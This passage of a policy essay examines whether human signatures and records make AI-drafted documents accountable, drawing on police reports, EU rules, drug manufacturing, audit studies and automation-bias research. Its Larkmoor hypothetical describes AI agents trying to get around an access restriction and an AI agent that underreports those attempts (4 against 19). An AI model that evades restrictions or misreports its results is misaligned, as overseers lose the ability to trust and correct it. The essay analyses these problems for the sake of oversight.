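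In early 2023, some scientific papers listed ChatGPT as an author. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, decided that chatbots should not be authors because they "cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity, and originality of the work". The committee requires human authors to agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work, which includes making sure that somebody investigates questions about its accuracy. An author can meet this duty without having done every part of the work, and in this respect the standard resembles a chief executive's position more than an engineer's seal does.

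The committee also wants authors to disclose how they used AI, so journals hold authors fully responsible for the text and require a notice as well. A journal can reject or retract the paper, and the author's employer may take further action. In February 2024 a journal published by Frontiers retracted a paper within days of publication because its illustrations included a rat with absurd anatomy and labels in no known language. The authors had credited the pictures to Midjourney, an AI image generator, but this disclosure did not lead anyone to check them properly before publication.

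### Police reports in California

Many American police departments use software that drafts a report from an officer's body-camera audio, and the officer then edits the draft. California's SB 524, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, required agencies to have a policy on such reports by 1 January 2026. The enacted text is in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, under the title *California SB 524*.

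A covered report must name every AI program used and include the statement "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer who prepared the report must sign to verify that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are "true and correct". The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and what footage the draft was based on.

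An earlier version of the bill required the notice on every page, but the enacted law also allows it "within the body of the text". LCW's *SB 524* (2025), a law firm's summary for public agencies, describes the earlier every-page requirement and recommends keeping every draft. Keeping every draft is more than the law requires, but it does no harm and might be useful in court.

The law defines AI more narrowly than the notice suggests. Its definition covers systems that automatically draft a narrative from camera recordings or an officer's dictation. It may not cover a general chatbot, even when an officer types notes into it and pastes the answer into a report.

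SB 524 sets no penalty. California already makes it a crime for an officer to file a report containing a material statement they know is false, but this does not cover errors they failed to notice. EFF, a digital rights group that supported the bill, worried that an officer whose testimony contradicted the report could say that the AI wrote that part and that they had not edited it well enough. The signature makes this excuse more embarrassing because the officer has vouched for the facts, but any punishment for carelessness has to come from the employer or from a court that stops believing the officer. Eric Atstupenas, the lawyer for an association of Massachusetts police chiefs, told a conference that "The software does not testify", according to Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* (2026).

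The requirement to save the AI's draft is the most useful part of the law. If an officer later says that a suspect reached for a weapon, the defence can check whether that sentence was in the draft or the officer added it. The law also prevents anyone from treating a draft as the officer's own statement, so errors that the officer corrects do not count as an earlier account. When the law passed, EFF pointed out that Draft One, the leading product, kept no log of who had written what, so agencies would need a different or redesigned product, or officers would have to save the drafts themselves.

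Agencies responded differently in their first year under the law. Fresno's police told KVPR, in *New state law requires additional safeguards when police use generative AI* (2025), that their software already produced a disclosure and an audit trail, so they did not expect much extra work. San Diego's police banned officers from writing reports with any AI program the department had not approved. In July 2026 the department began looking for one to approve, according to the Los Angeles Times' *San Diego looks at using AI to help officers write police reports* (2026). Los Angeles's $235 million deal with Axon, the maker of Draft One, includes a drafting tool.

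The state's police standards commission published a model policy that encourages review by a "responsible human author", but that passage covers administrative documents, not crime reports. SB 524 does not require agencies to report how often officers use AI or whether they follow the rules, so there is little evidence about compliance in the first year.

Adams and colleagues gave 92 police supervisors 80 reports, a quarter of them drafted with Draft One, without saying which ones involved AI. The supervisors could not tell the two kinds apart. They rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy, equivalent to a fall from the 50th to the 36th percentile, but approved both kinds at the same rate, about 22%. The accuracy result was only modestly significant (p = 0.038), and ratings of overall quality did not differ reliably. The supervisors judged how accurate the reports seemed, without comparing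 them with the body-camera footage.

Comparing a report directly with the footage can reveal worse errors. *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn't save time* (Fradella and White, 2026) describes an Australian test on a past case in which Draft One wrote that a person had threatened a woman's life. On the footage, the woman had said there were no threats. Careful checking also takes time, and saving time is the software's main attraction. The one randomised trial of its speed available in 2025 found no measurable difference in the time officers spent on reports, according to an Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysis, *SB 524* (2025).

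### What a bare notice did in Arizona

An Arizona arrest shows what can happen when a report discloses AI use but no record shows which parts the AI wrote. In October 2026 a state trooper arrested a man on suspicion of drunk driving and filed a report that ended with a notice that the officer had used Truleo, an AI drafting tool, and that the facts came solely from the officer's account. Commissioner Daniel Fenzel of the Maricopa County court released the man because the court could not tell which allegations the AI had written, and so could not decide whether there was probable cause. ABC15's *Court releases DUI suspect after AI-generated police report* (2026) reports that prosecutors later charged him.

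In a November domestic dispute case in the town of Gilbert, Commissioner Fenzel found probable cause for lesser charges but gave the police report limited weight because its notice did not explain how much the AI had contributed, according to ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*. He rejected the felony charge for a reason unrelated to AI. Gilbert's police said they knew of no other commissioner in the county who had raised such concerns.

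The state police's lawyer said in a statement, quoted by Pereira and Watts in *AI in arrest report prompts judge to release DUI suspect*, that the trooper "remains the author of the report" and has to check it against the footage. That makes the trooper responsible, but it doesn't show where the words came from, which is what Fenzel wanted to know. California's compulsory wording, "either fully or in part", would not have shown him that either. The saved first draft probably would have, if the court had been able to see it.

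Two days before the Gilbert arrest, the Maricopa County Attorney's Office had sent police agencies a draft of a longer notice. In it, the officer states that AI served only as a writing aid for grammar, organisation and clarity, and that the officer supplied all the facts, verified the final report and retains full responsibility for it. This notice is far more informative, but it would be false for many reports written with Draft One, because that tool drafts the narrative from the recording. An officer who copied it into such a report without thinking would be making a false statement in a notice meant to reassure the court.

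### Editorial responsibility under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires an organisation that publishes AI-generated text "with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest" to disclose that AI generated it. The duty does not apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and "a natural or legal person holds editorial responsibility for the publication of the content". This part of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, because the Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems but did not change this date.

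Lawmakers wrote the exemption with newspapers in mind. Without it, a newspaper whose reporters draft with AI would have to label much of its output, even though readers can already complain to an editor or sue the publisher. The exemption lets a newspaper publish without the label because someone is responsible for the text. The responsible party can be a company, so the exemption doesn't require a person's name, a signature or any statement.

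The Act does not define editorial responsibility. The European Media Freedom Act, another EU law, defines it for the media as effective control over the choice and organisation of content, whether or not national law makes the holder liable. On that definition, a publisher can hold editorial responsibility for a false sentence without having to compensate anyone for it. The Act also leaves open how thorough the review must be. Under an early draft of a code of practice on labelling, from December 2025, organisations that relied on the exemption would have recorded who held responsibility and when they approved the text.

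A publisher that omits a required label risks the same maximum fine as the provider of a non-compliant high-risk system. The fine is for the missing label, not for mistakes in the text. A company could therefore meet every condition of the exemption and still publish a wrong figure, so the exemption alone is a poor model for safety documents.

### Quality units in drug manufacturing

US federal rules require each drug manufacturer to have a quality control unit with the authority to approve or reject ingredients, finished drugs and any procedure or specification that affects a drug's quality. The master record for making a drug needs two handwritten signatures, one from the person who prepared it and another from a person who "independently checked" it. For each batch, the company must also record who carried out and who checked every significant step. These requirements apply whether or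 not anyone used AI.

In April 2026 the Food and Drug Administration sent a warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a Michigan company that had used AI agents to write drug specifications, procedures and production records. The agency objected to the quality unit's failure to review the documents properly, not to the use of AI, and said that an authorised person in that unit must review and clear whatever an AI agent produces. The company had also failed to validate its manufacturing process, a required test of whether the process reliably makes the drug to specification. The company told inspectors it had not known of this requirement because the AI agent had not mentioned it.

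That reply shows the risk of omissions, which signing rules handle badly. Someone who checks each sentence in an AI-drafted set of procedures may find them all correct and not notice that a procedure is missing. A quality unit is more likely to notice if its staff know what a complete set contains.

A drug made in breach of these rules is legally "adulterated", even if nothing is wrong with it. The agency can ask a court to seize the product or shut down production, and prosecutors can charge individuals. Under a 1975 Supreme Court decision, *United States v. Park*, a senior officer with the authority to prevent or correct a violation can be guilty of a misdemeanour without having known about it. Park, the president of a supermarket chain with rats in a Baltimore warehouse, was fined $250 although he had delegated sanitation to subordinates. An officer can raise the defence that they were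 powerless to prevent the violation. So a more senior person can be held responsible even though the unit approves the documents.

### When the duty should apply

Florida's local orders applied to any use of generative AI, but the Fifteenth Circuit had to list tools that lawyers did not need to disclose. The list included Westlaw Precision, a legal research service that has offered generative AI research since 2023. As AI spreads into ordinary software, a notice required for any use will soon appear on nearly every document, and readers will learn nothing from it. Requiring one also gives people a reason to hide their use of AI, particularly after decisions like Fenzel's.

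Requiring a notice only when AI contributed substantially avoids most of those notices. The EU uses a similar threshold in a separate rule that requires makers of AI systems to mark their output in machine-readable form. The rule exempts tools that help with "standard editing" or do not substantially alter the user's input. But someone has to judge whether a contribution is substantial, and in a company that person usually wants to conclude that it isn't.

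Rule 11, the engineer's seal and the quality unit apply in the same way whether or not AI was used. This is the better way to assign responsibility, because nobody gains by hiding the AI and nobody has to measure its share. However, it relies on a human being able to explain later where a claim came from. A signer can ask a colleague about a figure they drafted a year earlier, but an AI model may have been replaced by then, and its account of its own reasoning may be unreliable anyway. So there is a good case for also requiring records when AI contributed substantially, while keeping the duty to answer for the document regardless of AI use.

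Nobody needs to see those records unless there is a dispute, so a company can set the threshold low and keep more than it needs. The threshold matters more for a front-page notice, which has to be short.

### Whether to name the tool

Naming the program and its version lets an agency find and check the affected reports if a fault turns up later, such as a model version that drops negatives from transcripts. It also lets a defendant look for published error rates. *From Weapons to Events* (2026), a paper on AI tools that analyse police video, lists what someone needs to challenge an AI-generated claim: knowledge that AI generated it, the footage it cites, the model version, the output log, and the tool's error rate under the same conditions.

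SB 524 requires only part of that list. It requires the program's name, the footage and the first draft, but not the program's version or the rest of the output log. "Draft One" could refer to quite different software in January and in November, since a company can change a product's model without renaming it.

Naming the AI tool can also mislead readers, who may assume that a well-known tool is reliable or treat the tool as sharing the blame. Neither helps establish whether the document is correct. For most documents, the tool's name and version belong in the provenance record, where an investigator can find them.

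Safety reports by AI developers are an exception. If Larkmoor's newest model drafts a report on its own risks, readers need to know that, just as they needed to know that Claude Opus 4.6 had helped with its own tests. The developer should state in the report which model did the work and whether the report is about that same model.

### Larkmoor's wrong figure

Larkmoor's next quarterly summary states that its AI agents tried to get around an access restriction 4 times. The logs show 19 attempts. The agent that compiled the figure counted only the attempts that succeeded. The safety researcher, the engineer and the lawyer who reviewed the draft did not check the figure against the logs, which would have taken about an hour. The state agency finds the error four months later.

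| Rule applied to Larkmoor | Who signs | What they state | What Larkmoor keeps | Who answers for the wrong figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signer adopts everything (Rule 11) | The safety researcher | After a reasonable inquiry, the figures have evidence behind them | Nothing extra | The researcher, and normally Larkmoor too |
| Notice, signature and records (SB 524) | The researcher, as preparer | AI wrote some or all of it, using a named program; the facts are true and correct | The first AI draft, the name of whoever ran the agent, and the source material | The researcher has signed a false statement, but the law sets no penalty |
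| Editorial responsibility (EU) | Nobody | Nothing | Nothing, under the Act itself | Nobody, under this rule |
| Quality unit (US drug rules) | A preparer and an independent checker | Who prepared the record and who checked it | The signed record and any investigation | Larkmoor, and possibly a senior officer |

Under the Rule 11 approach, the researcher would probably be found in violation. The evidence was in the logs, a check would have taken an hour, and the other two reviewers' approval is no defence because the duty is personal. Larkmoor might avoid responsibility if it had trained its staff and required them to check AI output, as the Delaware firm had. If the researcher had been unsure, the rule would have allowed them to mark the figure as provisional. If an engineer's seal had been required, sealing the draft would have been a violation even with the right number, because someone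 who first saw the tests when the finished draft arrived did not have responsible charge.

SB 524's approach would make the error much easier to trace. The first draft would show that the 4 came from the agent and that no reviewer had changed it. The audit trail would lead to the logs, and a recount would soon find the missing 15. But SB 524 does not require anyone to save the AI's instructions, so it could remain unclear whether the agent had misunderstood its task or an employee had asked it to count only successes. This matters because in the second case a person caused the error. For a safety summary, the record should also include the prompts and the agent's intermediate steps.

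The EU exemption would not apply to the summary, which goes to an agency and not to the public. If Larkmoor published the summary in Europe, it could omit the label because three people had reviewed the text and Larkmoor held editorial responsibility. Other laws, such as those on false statements, would govern the wrong figure. Larkmoor could be fined for the missing label only if the review had been a pretence.

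A quality unit might well have caught the error if Larkmoor had told the checker to work from the logs and not the draft. The rules for drug makers deal better than the others with an error once it is found, because a company that finds an unexplained discrepancy must investigate it thoroughly, including in other batches it may have affected. At Larkmoor, this would mean recounting the figure for every earlier quarter in which an agent had compiled it. If the agent had used the same definition in those quarters, the agency would have several wrong summaries on file, each signed by someone who had found the draft plausible.

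## Whether signing makes statements more accurate

If somebody had signed Larkmoor's summary, the agency would have known whom to ask about the wrong figure. Supporters of a named officer also think a person who has to sign will check the figure first. Supporters of company liability doubt that a name adds much to the threat of a fine. Companies and auditors have used personal signatures long enough for researchers to measure what followed, and psychologists have tested parts of the idea in laboratories.

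### Officers who swore to their accounts

In June 2002, days after the telephone company WorldCom admitted to a major accounting fraud, the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of 947 large American companies to swear that their latest reports were materially true, or to explain under oath why they could not. The deadline for 688 of the companies was 14 August.

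In *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem examined share prices. If investors had learned something new from the certificates, shares in the certifying companies should have risen relative to the market, and shares in the others should have fallen. Neither happened. "The market had already sorted out which were good or bad," Haslem said in a Florida State University announcement (2007). On this view, investors already distrusted the companies whose officers would not sign.

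In a 2006 study of the same order, however, Hsihui Chang and colleagues found a small reaction. Certifying companies' shares rose, and the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed, which usually means that traders worry less about what others know. The 42 bank holding companies under the order gained an average of 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points on the day they certified, mostly because of banks that signed before the deadline. The gain varied with features that make a bank hard for outsiders to judge, such as risky lending. AI developers are also hard to judge, so investors might learn more from an AI developer's certificate than from a supermarket chain's.

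But share prices show only whether investors thought the certificate was news, not whether any officer found and fixed a mistake before signing. To study that, researchers look at the accounts, usually at accruals, which are adjustments for money a company has earned or owes but not yet received or paid. Many accruals are estimates, such as how many customers will never pay. Researchers predict a company's normal accruals from its sales and assets, and treat a large unexplained remainder as a sign that managers may be shaping the profit figure.

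Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys applied this method to American companies from 1987 to 2005. Manipulation through accruals rose steadily until Sarbanes-Oxley and then fell, as supporters of certification would hope. However, companies also began to do more of what accountants call real earnings management, such as cutting research spending or offering discounts at the end of the quarter to reach a profit target. The accounts are then accurate, but managers have distorted the business to improve them. An AI developer could do something similar by choosing an easier test and reporting its result accurately.

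Restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, at first became more common. The Government Accountability Office found that the share of listed companies announcing one rose from 3.7% in 2002 to 6.8% in 2005. The rise is more likely to reflect closer scrutiny than worse accounts, particularly after auditors began examining larger companies' internal controls in late 2004. A regulator that introduces signatures for safety summaries should likewise expect more corrections in the early years, and these would not prove that the signatures had failed.

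None of this isolates the effect of signing, because much else changed in the same months. Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *The Post-Enron CEO*, an article by a law firm, lists new commission rules, stricter listing requirements at both big stock exchanges and a federal task force on corporate fraud, all in the spring and summer of 2002. Sarbanes-Oxley became law two weeks before the August deadline and brought criminal penalties for false certificates, a new regulator for auditors and limits on what else auditors could sell to their clients. Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest audit firms, stopped auditing listed companies at the end of August, and its clients had to find new auditors. Executives had also just seen Enron's and WorldCom's managers disgraced. The certificates soon applied to every listed company, so there was no similar group without them for comparison.

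### Audit partners who sign in Britain

Countries began naming individual auditors at different times, which makes comparison easier. For a long time, the partner who led a company's audit in Britain or the United States signed only the audit firm's name. British partners have had to sign their own names for financial years ending in April 2009 or later.

Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, studied the first year of the British rule. Unexplained accruals fell, and fewer companies reported profits that reached an earnings threshold. Auditors also issued more qualified reports, in which they object to something in the accounts. Fees rose when adjusted for differences between clients and auditors, though the average increased only from $475,900 to $477,000.

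To test whether the rule was responsible, Carcello and Li compared British companies with similar ones in the United States and elsewhere in Europe, using a method called difference in differences. For example, if unexplained accruals fell by 5 points in Britain after the rule and by 3 points in countries where no rule changed, they would attribute the 2-point difference to the rule. This assumes that British companies would otherwise have followed the same trend as the others. Using this method, they attributed to the rule a fall equivalent to 4.1% of a company's assets, a large amount.

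The subtraction removes the effect of anything that changed both groups equally, as a worldwide recession might, but not the effect of something that happened only in Britain. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the American regulator of auditors, noted in its review of the study that Britain had introduced several other audit and reporting requirements at about the same time. Carcello and Li had acknowledged that those requirements might have produced their results. The financial crisis may also have affected the data, which came from that period.

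Evidence from the Netherlands, where partners also had to begin signing, is less encouraging. In *Audit quality effects of an individual audit engagement partner signature mandate*, Blay, Notbohm and colleagues (2014) compared Dutch audits under the rule with earlier Dutch audits and with audits in Britain, which had not yet adopted its own rule. They found no substantial change on several measures, and their calculations suggest they would have detected an effect large enough to matter economically. They thought Dutch audits might already have been good enough that signing could do little to improve them.

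*The facade of accountability* (2025), a later study, compares British companies with those in four European markets where partners already signed. It found that the British rule increased manipulation, through both accruals and real business decisions. Its explanation is that the signature reassured readers while the auditor remained just as dependent on the client's fees. Its comparison countries differ from Carcello and Li's, which may explain much of the disagreement. Legislators would be unwise to rely on either result while the two studies disagree about whether the reform helped or did harm.

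### Audit partners whom a form names in the United States

When the PCAOB asked for public comment on a British-style signature in 2009, the large audit firms objected that it would expose partners to lawsuits and raise costs without improving audits. The eventual rule was a compromise. For reports issued since 31 January 2017, the audit firm has had to name the partner on a separate form, which it files with the regulator within 35 days. The partner still signs the report itself in the firm's name.

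Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, found that audit quality and fees rose and audits finished sooner in the rule's first year. They compared that year with the year before and had no comparison group outside the rule, so the changes might have happened without it.

In *What's in a Name?*, Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019) made the same kind of before-and-after comparison, with between 2,203 and 3,226 companies depending on the measure. Some measures improved, as Burke and colleagues had found. The researchers then added comparison groups. One was large companies that had already named their audit partner at a shareholders' meeting and put the recording or transcript online. Because anyone could already identify those partners, the new form should have changed their behaviour less than other partners'. A second group was companies with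 audit reports from just before the rule took effect, and a third was British companies.

Eight of the nine measures of audit quality showed no statistically significant effect relative to the first two comparison groups. The exception was that, relative to both groups, companies began to recognise bad news in their profits faster than good news. With nine measures tested, this single positive result could be due to chance. Unexplained accruals also appeared to fall at companies with weak internal controls or a high risk of lawsuits, where a careful partner has more to find, but other measures didn't show the same pattern. Fees rose by about 4% relative to companies that had named their partners earlier, with no measurable rise relative to the other groups.

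A real effect can fail to reach statistical significance, so the researchers also calculated how large a missed effect could be. For the eight measures, it was at most a third of a standard deviation, a measure of how much companies differ. The data on unexplained accruals were consistent with anything from a fall worth 1.9% of assets to a rise worth 1.4%. The British fall of 4.1% is well outside that range. The American rule may have had a small benefit, but almost certainly not one as large as Carcello and Li reported for Britain.

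Studying a longer period gave much the same result. *Does the Disclosure of an Audit Engagement Partner's Name Improve the Audit Quality?* (2021) examines up to three years before and after the American rule. Its abstract reports better audits and higher costs. But when the researchers used British companies as the comparison group, they could not rule out that the naming requirement had made no difference.

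The British and American findings may differ partly because a British partner personally signs the document that investors read, whereas an American partner's name goes on a form that a colleague could file. The form also adds little to a partner's legal risk, which is why the audit firms accepted it. American partners already faced more lawsuits and regular inspections before 2017, so there may have been less carelessness left to correct. Cunningham and colleagues could not tell these explanations apart. The Dutch result weakens the idea that a personal signature makes the difference, since Dutch partners did sign. The simplest explanation is that part of the British improvement came from the other reforms.

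Names can still become useful to readers over time. *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024), by Aobdia, Castellani and Richardson, reports that when one of an audit partner's clients has to restate its accounts, shares in the partner's other clients do worse than those of other companies affected by the restatement. The difference averaged 0.86 percentage points in the surrounding days, and it was larger when the restatement was more serious. Investors therefore seem to look up who led an audit and lower their trust in that person's other work. Aobdia has worked for the PCAOB and still advises it, and the finding supports one of its rules. The study measures investors' reactions, so it doesn't show whether partners became more careful.

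Readers could learn much less from the name on a safety document than from the name on an audit. An audit partner may lead the audits of several listed companies, and a restatement publicly shows that something went wrong. A safety officer at Larkmoor would sign four summaries a year about one company, and the agency might never learn that a figure was wrong. It would take many years, and a habit of publishing corrections, before an outsider could learn much from the officer's name.

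### Signing at the top of the form

In 2012 Lisa Shu and four colleagues reported in the journal *PNAS* that people filled in a form more honestly if they signed it at the start instead of the end. They proposed that signing first reminds people of their morals while they can still act on them. Signing first appealed to governments because it cost almost nothing.

The paper contained three experiments. In two of them, with 101 and 60 participants, people did a paid task and then reported their earnings and travel costs on something like a tax form. The researchers secretly knew how well each person had done. The third used 13,488 car insurance policies. Customers had to report their odometer reading, and they had a reason to report too few miles because people who drive less can pay lower premiums. According to Collins, in *A default of disbelief*, the customers who signed at the top reported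 2,427.8 more miles per car, an increase of 10.25%.

Three researchers, one of whom had worked on the 2012 paper, repeatedly failed to reproduce this result while trying to build on it, so they asked the rest of the original team to help repeat the first experiment. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports six new experiments with 5,794 participants in all. The last one repeated the 2012 procedure with 1,235 people, compared with about 30 per group in the original. In 2012, the share of people who cheated differed between groups by 0.7 standard deviations. In the repeat, the difference was 0.07 and not statistically significant.

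Kristal and colleagues also noticed that, in the insurance data, customers in one group had driven about 75,000 miles on average before the experiment began and those in the other about 60,000. If the insurer had assigned more than 13,000 customers at random, the two averages should have been almost equal. In August 2021 the three professors who write the blog Data Colada showed that someone had fabricated the data. The miles driven between odometer readings were spread evenly from zero to 50,000 and then stopped, whereas real drivers' mileage clusters around a typical figure. *PNAS* retracted the paper on 13 September 2021, according to a co-author's note in Many Co-Authors' *Living #100* (2023). In 2023 Data Colada also reported signs of tampering in the first laboratory experiment.

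The experiments in this episode mainly compared signing at one position on the page with signing at another, so they don't show that signatures do nothing, though people sometimes cite them as proof. Only one of the six new experiments included people who signed nothing. It found no difference, but Kristal and colleagues say they don't have enough evidence to compare signing with not signing.

In a 2025 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Janis Zickfeld and colleagues tested 21 honesty oaths on 21,506 British and American participants, who played a game in which they could keep more money by under-reporting their income. Ten of the oaths raised honest payment by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points compared with no oath, and the best nearly halved evasion. The other eleven had no clear effect, and neither experts nor laypeople were good at predicting which wording would work. A legislator drafting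 a certificate for safety officers could therefore sensibly test several versions before choosing one.

All these experiments tested people who knew the truth and were tempted to hide it for a few dollars. An oath might discourage a Larkmoor manager from asking an agent to count only successful attempts. It would have had much less effect on the three reviewers, who believed the figure of 4 was right.

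### When answering to somebody improves judgement

Accountability experiments come closer to the reviewers' situation because they test how carefully people think when they know they will be questioned. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed this research in 1999 and concluded that accountability improves thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. People must learn that they will be answerable before they form an opinion, and they must not know what the audience wants to hear. It also helps if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy, asks how people reached their judgement, and has a legitimate reason for asking.

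In a 1989 experiment, Philip Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger asked people for their thoughts on political controversies and told some of them that they would have to justify their views to somebody. Those who knew the other person's politics shifted their stated opinions in that direction, while those who didn't know considered more sides of the question. People who committed to an opinion before learning that they would have to justify it mostly produced more reasons why they had been right.

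Thinking harder doesn't always make people more accurate. In another 1989 experiment, Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict students' grades from useful information, such as hours of study, mixed with irrelevant details. The irrelevant details weakened the predictions, especially among people who expected to justify their answers, apparently because those people tried to use everything. Lerner and Tetlock also found that accountability does little when the person lacks the knowledge the task requires. A lawyer who is accountable for a hacking test may read it more slowly but still not know what a crashed run looks like.

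Experiments with professional auditors have given mixed results. Todd DeZoort, Paul Harrison and Mark Taylor (2006) found that auditors under stronger accountability pressure worked harder, agreed with one another more and judged more cautiously. Such caution makes audits more expensive but not necessarily better. Naming can also make auditors less cautious. *Impact of the disclosure of audit engagement partners on audit quality* cites a 2017 paper by Cianci and colleagues in which audit partners made more aggressive judgements about write-downs under a naming or signature rule. In accounting, "aggressive" usually means closer to the figure that makes the client look better.

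In most of the psychology experiments, participants risk nothing more than an awkward conversation, usually in a single session. In a longer study published in 2017, Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand people to different kinds of accountability in a ten-month forecasting tournament. Forecasters who were held accountable were more accurate than those who were not. Holding them accountable for whether their forecasts came true improved accuracy more than holding them accountable for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. This qualifies the older advice to question people about their methods. But the forecasters kept finding out whether they had been right, while someone who signs a statement that a model is safe may not find out for years, if ever.

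### What to expect from a signature on a safety summary

The accounting evidence gives no reason to expect that naming someone will, by itself, make statements much more accurate. The best American studies found little or no effect, in a profession with settled standards and regular inspections. AI safety has neither, so signing may correct more carelessness there, as it seemed to at companies with weak controls. But people in AI safety also agree less about what careful work looks like, which could reduce the benefit.

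Larkmoor's timetable could matter as much as the signature. If the safety researcher learns in the first week of the quarter that they will sign, and that the agency will ask how the agents counted attempts, they have a good reason to check the counting rule before anyone has a figure to defend. If the company instead asks for a signature on the day the finished draft arrives, after telling the board that the quarter went well, Lerner and Tetlock's review suggests that the researcher would mostly look for reasons to believe the draft.

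It is harder to keep the signer from guessing what the audience wants. Larkmoor's researcher knows that the company would like a reassuring summary, and an outside verifier knows what its client would like. The agency can counter this a little by asking questions the signer can't prepare for. For example, it might pick two figures from each summary and ask the signer to trace them to the logs. This would also give the signer some of the feedback the forecasters had, because the signer would learn of a wrong figure within weeks.

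All of this evidence concerns statements that people wrote about their own work or other people's. When a listed company's chief executive has to certify the accounts, sub-certification can pass the pressure down to the finance head of a subsidiary, who may order a second stock count. An AI agent that compiles Larkmoor's figures has no job or licence to lose. Larkmoor can instruct it to recount and can test whether it does, but the signature puts pressure only on the people around the agent. Any improvement in accuracy therefore depends on whether those people can find the agent's mistakes when they look.

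## Whether a signer can check safety work done by AI

Some critics doubt that people can reliably find an AI system's mistakes even when they look. If they are right, requiring a person to sign for the system's figures will mostly determine in advance who is blamed for errors.

### Blame that lands on the nearest human

Elish (2019) named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

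Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and drained cooling water from the reactor. The operators thought the system had too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no gauge that showed the water level directly, so the operators had to infer it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about the blocked pipe that started the trouble. Larkmoor's researcher is in a similar position if they can read only the agent's draft, which would give the figure as 4 whether the logs showed 4 attempts or 19.

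The second example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and they had to take over during the hardest few minutes of the flight. An engineer who stops running tests may similarly lose the ability to recognise a bad test.

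In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), a survey of 41 policies, Ben Green argues that people mostly can't do the supervising these policies require. Green argues that the policies therefore make faulty tools look acceptable, since agencies and vendors can point to the human in charge. Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should justify using it, show evidence that the proposed supervision works, and get public approval.

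Green wrote about algorithms that help governments make decisions about people, where a reviewer may have only minutes per case. Someone who signs a quarterly summary has weeks and can go back to the evidence. But a signature could still lead a state agency to accept an AI-drafted summary it would otherwise have questioned, which is the most relevant part of Green's argument here.

### When a signer is not a scapegoat

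The operators at Three Mile Island had misleading instruments, minutes to act and no say in the design of the control room. Larkmoor's chief technology officer can order the logs, set aside staff time to read them and refuse to sign. It is fair to blame an officer who has all those powers and signs without using any of them.

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish weak and strong forms of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The bias is weak when someone follows the machine without consulting readily accessible contrary evidence, and strong when the person knows about that evidence and follows the machine anyway. They think the weak form is plausibly negligence. On that view, the researcher who signed for 4 attempts was negligent, because checking the logs would have taken only an hour.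 If the only contrary evidence had been scattered through two million transcripts, the researcher would have a much better excuse.

Access to evidence depends largely on the company. A senior officer can change that access, but a junior engineer who sub-certifies tests that agents designed and ran usually can't, so the engineer is much closer to the position of Elish's operators. A rule can reduce the risk by setting a minimum rank for the signer and protecting anyone who refuses to sign. But time, records and the power to refuse help only if people who check a machine's work tend to notice its errors.

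### What people do once a machine has answered

In the 1990s, psychologists working with NASA used flight simulations to test how well people check an automated aid. Skitka's *Automation* describes an experiment in which 80 students tracked a target and watched gauges, half of them with an aid that announced events and recommended responses. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters had told the students that the aid made mistakes and that the gauges were always right.

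Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter followed all six. They believed the aid was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%, so they weren't following it out of blind trust. Overall, though, students with the aid gave more correct responses, about 89 out of 100 against 84. AI drafting could have the same mixed effect on safety documents, leaving fewer errors in total but more of the kind that reviewers overlook.

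A second reader may not help much. In another of Skitka's experiments, pairs were as likely as individuals to miss what the aid missed and to follow its wrong instructions. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the research, found the bias in experts as well as novices and concluded that neither training nor instructions could prevent it. Larkmoor's three reviewers therefore offer weaker protection than three independent checks, particularly if they all read the same draft.

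The results on accountability are mixed. In a 2000 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick told some students that they would have to answer for either the accuracy of their decisions or their overall performance. Those students made fewer errors of both kinds, which is the best laboratory evidence that having to answer for a machine's work makes people check it. But in *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found no significant effect from imposing accountability on professional pilots. The pilots who said they already felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but that comparison was made after the experiment, so it may only show that careful pilots feel responsible.

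One likely reason the pilots and students differed is that the pilots already knew they were answerable for the aircraft, so being held accountable by the experimenters added little. Safety researchers may be more like the pilots than the students. Some pilots also remembered seeing confirming signs that their instruments had not shown, so an honest signer might report a check that never happened.

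In a later experiment on AI-assisted hiring, telling people about the system's past errors led them to check its advice more thoroughly, but telling them about their responsibility did not. Showing Larkmoor's signer a list of the agent's earlier mistakes might therefore do more good than another paragraph about the signer's legal duties.

### Doctors who check AI advice

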